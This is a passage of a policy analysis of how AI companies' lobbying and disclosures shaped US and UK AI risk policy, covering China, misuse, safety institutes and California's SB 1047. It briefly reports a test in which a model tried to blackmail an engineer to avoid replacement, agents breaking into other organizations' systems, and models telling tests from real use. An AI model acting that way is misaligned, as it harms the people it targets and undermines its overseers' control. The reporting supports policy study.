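| OpenAI | Keep strict chip controls on China and consider extending them; help allies adopt American AI | A voluntary partnership in which government shares intelligence and tools against cyber, biological and similar threats | No specific request | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security for companies that join the partnership, with SB 1047 as the example |
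| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, including on Nvidia's H20, and action against smuggling | Government capacity to test models for biological and cyber risks; compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risks | A study of security requirements for keeping control of "highly agentic" models | No request about state AI laws |
| Google | "Balanced" export controls that do not put American companies at a disadvantage | Voluntary evaluations; no liability for developers when customers misuse a model | No specific request | Preemption of state laws that affect frontier models |
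| Meta | No export controls on open models | Nothing quoted | Nothing quoted | Nothing quoted |
| a16z | Support for startups and open-source models so that the US stays ahead | Enforcement of existing laws against harmful uses, with new law only where there are gaps | Opposition to regulating how developers build models | Federal leadership on AI models; states punish harmful conduct within their borders |

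The companies differed widely in how much they invoked China. OpenAI raised it on nearly every topic, including copyright, where it claimed that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not. Google wrote of a global competition but named China only in a passage about patents.

None of the requests in the table would have created a binding duty aimed at loss of control. Anthropic's study came closest, but it was the last item in a list about protecting laboratories from theft and foreign misuse. The a16z position would have ruled out such duties, because they concern how developers train and test models. Ramaswamy and colleagues dismissed such requirements as resting on "speculative fear".

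The audience may partly explain the silence. The word "safety" hardly appears in OpenAI's submission, and Platformer found it once in Google's and not at all in Meta's. Anthropic used it only in names, such as that of the government's AI Safety Institute, and presented its concerns as matters of national security. Chinese laboratories and foreign hackers fit easily into a submission about national rivalry, but an AI system that acts against its own developer is not a foreign adversary, so a company that wants to raise that problem in those terms has to describe it as something else.

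Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, looked for the same pattern across all 10,068 comments. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to assign each comment two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". They concluded that the industry was divided on many issues but stressed American leadership and light regulation, and that it generally did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception.

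The study's close reading supports that conclusion better than its automated count does. In a trial, two language models agreed on a comment's outlook only about 85% of the time. The instructions also listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but said to label comments about American leadership in international competition as "national security hawks". The study therefore can't reliably measure how often companies cited China to argue against regulation and how often they cited it to ask for protection.

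### What the Action Plan adopted

The plan appeared in July 2025, and several of its recommendations resemble the companies' requests. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, and it praised faster permits for data centers and energy, which OpenAI and Google had also wanted. Meta and a16z got support for open models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open source models* describes this support as a turn away from containing China by limiting access to American technology, a policy the administration had seemed likely to continue.

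Other requests were less successful. The plan called for stronger export controls, but Anthropic responded that strict controls, along with transparency standards for AI development, were still needed. The White House did not preempt state AI laws. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, an analysis by a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, reports that the plan proposed to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" AI regulations. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that preemption requires an act of Congress, so the plan could not have granted it.

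The plan also addressed the control of AI systems, through research rather than regulation of developers. It recommended investing in breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within set limits even if it works against them, and robustness research aims to build systems that still work under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The White House justified the investment on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. It thus treated controllability as something the military needs from AI.

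OpenAI had not asked for such a program, and Google had gone no further than safety benchmarks and technical mitigations. The closest match came from a think tank outside the industry, the Institute for Progress, which had asked for "moonshots" in research to solve AI reliability and security. It also wanted government evaluation of models, better export controls and support for American open-source AI. A researcher who compared the plan only with the companies' submissions could easily credit the companies with ideas that officials might have taken from the institute or already had.

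### Whether the submissions changed the plan

The submissions meet the first two steps of the test for influence on lighter regulation, because they are good evidence of what companies wanted and the public comment process is an identifiable channel. They don't show that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic wanted loss of control ranked below misuse. The evidence that a16z wanted this is stronger, because a16z asked the government to punish harmful uses and leave model development alone. That request in effect ranks misuse above loss of control, though a16z never described it as a ranking.

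The third step fails for most of the plan, because officials had committed themselves before the companies submitted their comments. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI, and repealed it shortly after taking office. His order of January 23, 2025, made American dominance the goal. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In its request for comments, the administration asked how to avoid burdensome requirements on the private sector. OpenAI opened its submission by quoting Trump's order, which suggests that the company was adapting to the administration at least as much as the reverse.

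Requests that went beyond the administration's known views are a better test of influence. Anthropic's call for transparency standards was one such request, and it failed. Meta's campaign for open models is the most likely case of influence, because the policy appears to have changed. Meta had also held its position for some time. The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI* describes an earlier submission in which the company warned a Commerce Department agency that restrictions would let other countries take the lead. But IFP also wanted support for open models, and DeepSeek's success may have persuaded officials on its own. The public record does not show how much each of these contributed.

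It also leaves out whatever companies and investors told Trump's advisers before he took office. If donors shaped the campaign's view of AI in 2024, the comments of March 2025 would look redundant even though the industry had considerable influence. Showing that would require campaign records, such as drafts of the platform.

### Opposite requests from the same premise

Companies that believe China is close behind disagree about which policies should follow, most sharply over chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and remove limits on how much computing power those countries could buy. Google, itself a cloud provider, objected that the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers.

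Anthropic wanted tighter rules. Countries in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic asked the government to consider lowering that limit because smugglers might exploit it. It also asked for controls on the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text. Generating text matters because developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed.

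Nvidia has argued for looser controls because, in its view, Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, and the United States will lose both the revenue and the world's dependence on its technology. The administration had some sympathy for the goal of preserving that dependence. When the White House (2025) released the Action Plan, it quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who wanted to ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology".

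Each request suits the company that made it, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. Either company could still be right about security, but these interests are a reason to check their claims separately.

Competition with China has also been used to argue both for and against restricting open-weight models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the military, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), by the national security think tank CNAS, recounts that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee took this as a reason for a bill that could effectively have prohibited open release. The paper itself argues that the United States must lead in open models. Meta argued in 2025 that controls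 on open models would let companies such as DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on. In August 2026, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, released new open models with an essay on the disadvantages American developers face against Chinese rivals, including in training data. Fortune also suggested a commercial motive, since Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

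Some companies have paid to spread the argument outside official channels. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, warned about China to oppose antitrust bills in the early 2020s, before AI regulation was a major issue in Congress. Meta also sponsored Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a published conversation in which Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told an audience including policymakers that the United States had to move faster. Such campaigns show that a company found the argument useful, but not that it persuaded any official.

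### Nvidia and the H200

The best test of company influence over China policy is Nvidia's effort to sell Chinese customers the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months and cultivated a close relationship with Trump. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved buyers in China.

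This case meets the test better than the Action Plan does. Nvidia had a specific aim and a direct channel. The decision also went against the administration's own Action Plan, which had called for stronger export controls less than five months earlier. If officials had simply been following their existing views, they would more likely have refused.

The public record makes Nvidia's influence probable but does not prove it. Trump may have wanted the sales as part of a wider bargain with Beijing, or believed that Chinese dependence on American chips was good for the United States. Lau and colleagues establish the order of events but not the reason for the decision. Choosing between these explanations would require a memo that recorded the reasons, or testimony from officials who had opposed the sales.

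In the licenses that followed, the Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Lau and colleagues cite. Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman show that by May 11, 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers. Tencent was to receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

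Congress then moved the other way. By late November 2026, members of both parties wanted to attach chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, with support from the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the sources for the restrictions' wording, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The Commerce Department had already issued a rule on November 16 to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Lau and colleagues write that the push gained momentum when Huang resigned in November over a personal scandal and Nvidia's board reinstated him under pressure from Trump. The licensing records, which came out on November 19, also gave critics a policy reason to act.

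Nvidia's success depended heavily on one decision-maker and provoked opposition elsewhere. It also weakens the argument that competition with China is a reason to avoid safety rules, because the administration thought state regulation would endanger a narrow American lead but was willing to let Nvidia sell China some of the hardware needed to close the gap.

However, the case concerns exports and does not show whether Nvidia had any view on misuse or loss of control. The company's influence over export decisions may not extend to decisions about those risks.

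### Rivalry as a reason for safety rules

Many people who make the argument from competition have no AI products to sell. The think tanks CNAS and IFP, for example, make the case for American leadership, as the companies do. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. That could be opportunism, or it could equally be the response of people who had long warned about Chinese competition and then saw it happen. Executives can also believe in a threat that is good for business. The test for influence depends only on what a company wanted and did, so it can be applied without settling whether its executives are sincere.

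If the race with China is as serious as the argument claims, it justifies some burdens on American developers too. Whether a company accepts those burdens is more revealing than its tone. Anthropic accepted some when it asked for security standards at AI laboratories and government testing of foreign and domestic models. Anthropic had found in its own tests that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. OpenAI saw the same danger from Beijing but wanted its partnership with the government to be "purely voluntary".

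Safety rules could also help American companies compete. OpenAI warned against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models because the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate them. If customers choose AI partly by whether they trust it, credible testing gives companies an advantage. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the policy research nonprofit IAPS called for both building trust in American AI and denying advantages to adversaries.

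Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warn that competition may also push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. American law can remove this disadvantage among American companies by slowing them all equally.

US law cannot bind Chinese developers, so limiting the race between the two countries would require an agreement. The US-China dialogue announced in September 2026 offers at least a venue for negotiating one. Neither government would slow down much unless it could check that the other had done the same. Agreeing on measures against loss of control may be easier than agreeing on measures against misuse, because a system that escapes its developer's control in either country could harm both, while each government may want to keep some hostile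 uses of AI for itself.

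## The emphasis on misuse by bad actors

When American officials and AI companies discuss the dangers of AI in detail, they mostly discuss what hostile people could do with it. Closed-model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have four reasons to welcome that emphasis. With misuse, someone outside the company is to blame, the company can supply much of the remedy, tests can demonstrate the danger, and police and security agencies already exist to act on it. The companies' conduct is better evidence for some of these motives than for others.

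### What misuse offers a closed-model developer

A developer can blame the criminal when someone uses its model in an attack, but it has nobody else to blame when the model causes harm on its own. Google argued in advance for holding users responsible in 2025, when it asked the White House not to make developers liable for what customers do. But reports of misuse embarrass developers too. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model, Claude, for espionage. A company that cared only about shifting blame could have closed the accounts and kept quiet, although it would have looked worse if a victim had revealed the episode first.

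The evidence on remedies fits the commercial motive better. Developers can filter dangerous answers, check who their customers are, ban accounts and limit a model to chosen users, all without slowing the training of the next model. Anthropic has used most of these measures. However, filters use computing power and block some legitimate scientists, and a restricted release reduces sales. Developers can also take some measures against loss of control themselves, such as monitoring what agents do inside the company, so the commercial objection applies mainly to measures that could halt a training run or keep a model out of internal use.

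One way to test for misuse is to give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. In January 2024 OpenAI published such an experiment with 100 participants and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage in gathering information about biological threats. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, since the tests had not shown that the models would give such help.

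In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and how it responds to them. The revision made measurability an explicit condition for full tracking, which includes thresholds that trigger safeguards. A risk also had to be "net new", among other criteria. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself or undermine its own safeguards in a lower category for further research. This is good evidence that OpenAI ranked some loss-of-control risks below misuse, and that ease of testing was one reason. It isn't evidence of a general preference for misuse, since OpenAI also put nuclear and radiological weapons in the lower category. The revision contains no request that governments adopt the same order.

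The measurability argument also has a weakness. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. That makes loss of control hard to test for, but it also makes reassuring results on misuse less reliable.

The last reason is that governments already have institutions for dealing with bad actors. Prosecutors can charge a hacker under laws that predate AI, and intelligence agencies can track a weapons program, but no agency has a long-standing duty to supervise software that acts against everyone's instructions. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the White House to invest in the science of testing AI for "national security and public safety risks". Security agencies are also potential customers. The AI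 Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* noted in February 2025 that major AI companies had recently announced plans to integrate their models into national security work. Developers that sell to security agencies may come to describe risks in those agencies' terms, but none of these sources shows that the sales came before the emphasis on misuse.

### The dispute over open-weight models

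Most remedies for misuse require the developer to keep control of access to its model, and a company gives up that control when it publishes the model's parameters. A law requiring every developer to check its customers would therefore add to Anthropic's expenses but nearly prohibit open-weight releases.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz replied that policymakers should count only the risk a model adds to what people can already do:

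added risk = (chance of harm with the model) − (chance of harm with existing tools)

Mark Zuckerberg argued in an open letter in July 2024 that, because models learn from information already on the internet, the starting point should be whether a model enables more harm than a quick search would. Meta built this idea into its February 2025 safety framework, which reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz applied the argument to law when it asked governments to rely on existing rules first, as it had during the fight over SB 1047.

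The argument has independent support. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions developed the concept in early 2024 under the name "marginal risk", and found that most studies of open models had not measured it. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency adopted the approach and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models, and that the government should monitor them instead. Meta had lobbied the agency for this outcome, but the academic work was already public, so the decision is weak evidence of Meta's influence.

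Closed-model developers do not reject the idea either. In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic judged catastrophic misuse against what people could do with search engines and textbooks. The disagreement is over what counts as "existing tools". If they include the previous generation of AI models, a series of small increases can go unnoticed. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1%, regulators tolerate any release that adds less than half a percentage point, and five successive models each add 0.4 points. Every release passes, yet the chance of an attack has tripled to 3%. If regulators instead compared each model with a world without AI, the total increase by the third model would be 1.2 points, well over the limit. But that stricter comparison may lead a regulator to ban a model that adds almost nothing to what everyone can already download.

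The two camps overlap. OpenAI's leading models were closed, but the company made an added-risk argument in its April 2025 framework, which allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

The two camps clashed publicly over Anthropic's espionage report. Senator Chris Murphy responded to it by calling for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him and using dubious studies to have open models regulated out of existence. His charge would need evidence that Anthropic published the report for that purpose, and he offered none. LeCun had an interest in open release, as Anthropic had in closed models.

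### Biological risk: company thresholds and government policy

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He cited a study Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts. In October President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and started work on stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Many other warnings also preceded the order, so the timing does not show that Amodei's influenced it. The order also listed the ability to evade human control through deception as one sign of a dangerous model, so at this stage concern about biological weapons had not displaced concern about loss of control.

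Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published one in December. Both companies promised to add protections once a model reached a stated level of capability. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements with the same two companies in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Both the institute and its agreements survived Trump's repeal of Biden's order.

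According to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary by Wildeford (2025), Anthropic then proposed on March 6, 2025 that the government require testing before release once models reached AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's own framework defines ASL-3 as the level at which a model could substantially help people with basic technical training to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

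On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, saying it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability level that requires them. The system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, described a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent.

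On June 3 the government told the renamed institute to evaluate models for biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, but did not make testing compulsory. In July the AI Action Plan repeated that task and called on federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. That duty falls on laboratories and DNA suppliers, not on AI developers. It probably had little to do with Claude Opus 4, because Trump had ordered a revision of the screening rules on May 5, more than two weeks before the model came out.

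The Claude Opus 4 system card also allows a rough comparison between the two risks. It reported that, in a fictional test scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Officials who read the card would have found evidence about both biological misuse and a model acting against its operators' wishes, but the institute's new instructions, issued 12 days later, named only misuse. Anthropic itself had activated a new level of protection in response to the biological tests but not the blackmail. Officials may have followed the company's priorities, or they may have set their own before reading the card. The short interval makes the second explanation more likely.

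### Cyber risk: the espionage report and Mythos

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its report on November 13. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group, which had targeted about 30 organizations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. Outside experts could not verify much of this because the report gave few technical details.

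Congress reacted quickly. On November 26 the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify, and on December 17 another Anthropic employee, Logan Graham, appeared before the committee. The report clearly helped set the agenda for a hearing, but the executive branch did not change course. Trump signed an order in December to protect AI companies from differing state laws, and in March 2026 he released a national cyber strategy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Neither directly addressed the national security risks of the most capable models. The administration first did so in June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

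On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would release Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a plan to examine models before release. An early draft would have made the examinations mandatory. In May, Trump declined to sign a version that asked for 90 days of access.

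He signed the final order on June 2. It calls for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before a wider release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. The White House completed the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

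Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a sharp change of position, and Tom's Hardware called it clearly a response to Mythos and similar models. This is the best evidence that a company's disclosure can influence how governments rank risks. Anthropic had asked for government testing since 2025, and policy changed soon after it publicly announced the model's abilities. Mythos also seems to have had more effect than the espionage report, even though the report described a crime rather than a capability. One possible reason is that officials could have the vulnerabilities checked, while the details of the espionage campaign remained with Anthropic.

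The case that this would not have happened without Anthropic is weaker. If the company had released nothing, another developer would probably have built a similar model before long, so Anthropic may have affected the timing more than the outcome. Security officials were also pushing in the same direction. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times, describes the order as a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security.

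Anthropic also had little favor with the administration. Shortly before Mythos appeared, the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology. So if Mythos changed policy, it did so because officials believed the evidence. Signs of ordinary lobbying are more likely to be found in the drafts between April and June, when somebody persuaded the White House to drop the mandatory review and cut the period from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, but the public reports do not show whether he or any company brought about those changes.

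The order's benchmark measures what a model can do to computer systems, whether or not a person has told it to, so it could flag a model that is dangerous because of either misuse or loss of control. But the order pairs the benchmark with prosecution, patches and a say for the government in who gets early access. All three remedies are better suited to an attacker than to a model that escapes its developer's control.

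### How two AI safety institutes lost the word "safety"

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Both institutes changed their names in the first half of 2025.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 14, 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 3, 2025 |
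| Stated reason | To reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications | To support innovation and stop the use of national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" |
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| New or expanded work | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Assessing foreign AI, serving as industry's main contact in government, resisting foreign regulation |
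| Work set aside | Bias and freedom of speech | None specified |

In Britain the institute's duties changed less than its name. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The announcement did not mention loss of control, which had been part of the institute's founding remit. But ten days later Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government could not ignore them. He also instructed the institute to test both open and closed models, so neither kind of developer was exempt.

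One critic, Michael Birtwhistle of the research organization the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the government appeared to be moving from safety toward national security (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) describes the two as separate developments. A different government unit negotiated the agreement, and nothing in either announcement suggests that Anthropic asked for the new name. It is at least as plausible that the government wanted to stay close to Washington, since Vice President Vance had mocked talk of AI safety in Paris three days before the renaming.

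The evidence of company requests is better in the United States. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI suggested turning the institute into a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, drawing on expertise in national security and economic competitiveness. Less than three months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" for testing and research and gave it work on both subjects. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the institute, which it also did.

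These requests may have helped keep the institute open under an administration that might have closed it. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie credited the survival of its core mission to support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged and kept "safety" in the name. The word was gone within about a week, but OpenAI's proposal had not asked for its removal, and the administration independently disliked it. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI influenced the "front door" role, but this evidence does not show that it influenced the demotion of loss of control.

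Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" did more to set the ranking of risks than CAISI's name did. He told CAISI to concentrate on dangers that tests could already show, and gave cyber, biological and chemical risks as examples. The only passage about AI systems behaving covertly and maliciously concerned systems made by adversaries. An American model that deceived its own developer did not fit either category well.

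CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit these priorities and in May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The White House had that announcement taken down, and in June it told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center's power and called for it to get more resources. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

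OpenAI's support does not fit the suspicion that developers want a weak tester. The support may still be self-interested, because the alternative in June 2026 was more control by security agencies, which could delay a release for reasons that companies could not see. A familiar civilian office with voluntary agreements is easier to work with. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted text that would establish such an office in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

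### Older worries about misuse and wider company frameworks

The security agencies already knew, independently of AI companies, that people might misuse technology. The US health department issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded and eleven before Anthropic. Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in 2016. Officials who simply extended such programs to AI would have put misuse first, even if no company had expressed a view.

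Developers' own policies extend beyond misuse. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's covers models that could carry out AI research on their own, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind added an approach to models that might deceptively undermine human control. Meta's framework, published that month, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's framework was thus the most exclusively about misuse, even though misuse rules would burden Meta most as an open-weight developer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies choose which risks to cover purely out of commercial interest, unless Meta chose the risks for which the added-risk argument was easiest to make.

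The British institute continued to work on loss of control after its renaming. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with Anthropic and Amazon among its partners. So at least one frontier developer was helping to pay for government-led work on a risk that companies are said to want governments to neglect. But research grants impose no duties on developers, so the fund is weaker evidence of what regulation Anthropic would accept.

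American agencies also acted after developers' own agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. In October the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and CAISI's successor issued guidance on "control incidents", which the NSA (2026) defines as significant actions by agents that have real-world effects and that the user did not intend. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down undesired behavior, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The ten practices are voluntary, and members of an industry consortium commented on them before publication. In November NIST, the parent agency of CAISI's successor, proposed adding misuse, malfunction and unintended actions to its general guidance on computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response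 Road Map*.

The center's formal instructions changed less. After Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late November 2026, the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matched Lutnick's June 2025 text almost word for word, apart from the new term. Its examples of demonstrable risks were still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

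## The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, then a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February, and the Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1, according to Fortune (2024). Both houses approved an amended version in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill covered both misuse and loss of control, and many companies made their requests in signed letters, so readers can check the letters and drafts to see whether any company tried to remove one risk from the bill and keep the other.

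### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

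The bill would have required developers of these models to guard against "critical harm", which it defined by cause and scale. The first three rows of the table list the main kinds, and a further clause covered other harms of similar severity.

| Provision | Content | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical harm from weapons | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mainly misuse |
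| Critical harm from cyberattacks | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions | Both |
| Critical harm from autonomous conduct | The same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a human | Mainly loss of control |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against theft and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated hackers | Mainly misuse |
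| Shutdown capability | The ability to stop training and every copy under the developer's control | Mainly loss of control |
| Safety and security protocol | A written plan, in place before training, for tests, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown | Both |
| Limits on use and release | No release, and no use beyond training and evaluation, at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Both |
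| Audits | A yearly check by an outside auditor from 2026 | Both |
| Incident reports | Notice to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of a theft, malicious use or unrequested autonomous behavior that raises the risk of critical harm | Both |
| Checks on computing customers | Data centers identify customers who buy enough computation to train a covered model, and can cut them off | Both |
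| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against employees or contractors who report violations or dangerous models | Both |

The clause on autonomous conduct addressed a gap in criminal law. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent, so they may have nobody to charge when a model acts on its own. The bill's test was therefore whether the model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done the same thing.

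The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It already contained a version of the added-risk argument that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz used to defend open-weight models.

The bill's limits on use applied inside the company as well as to public releases. That matters for loss of control because a developer's own agents can cause harm before any customer has access to them. But the bill made an exception for "reasonable evaluation", so the limits might not have covered the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. The bill might still have required OpenAI to report the break-in if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

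Under the bill, California's attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. Fines would apply only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for a repeat violation, so a developer that had spent $100 million would owe up to $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask for a court order even before any harm had occurred. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its safety protocol was and how it compared with those of similar companies.

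The bill's whistleblower protection was broader than its other rules. An employee could report a dangerous model to the state even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small for those other rules to apply.

### Where companies and investors stood

OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill on August 21, after months of talks with Wiener's staff. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China, and that states could handle problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. He accepted the aim of safe development and discussed chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but did not mention loss of control or the shutdown requirement.

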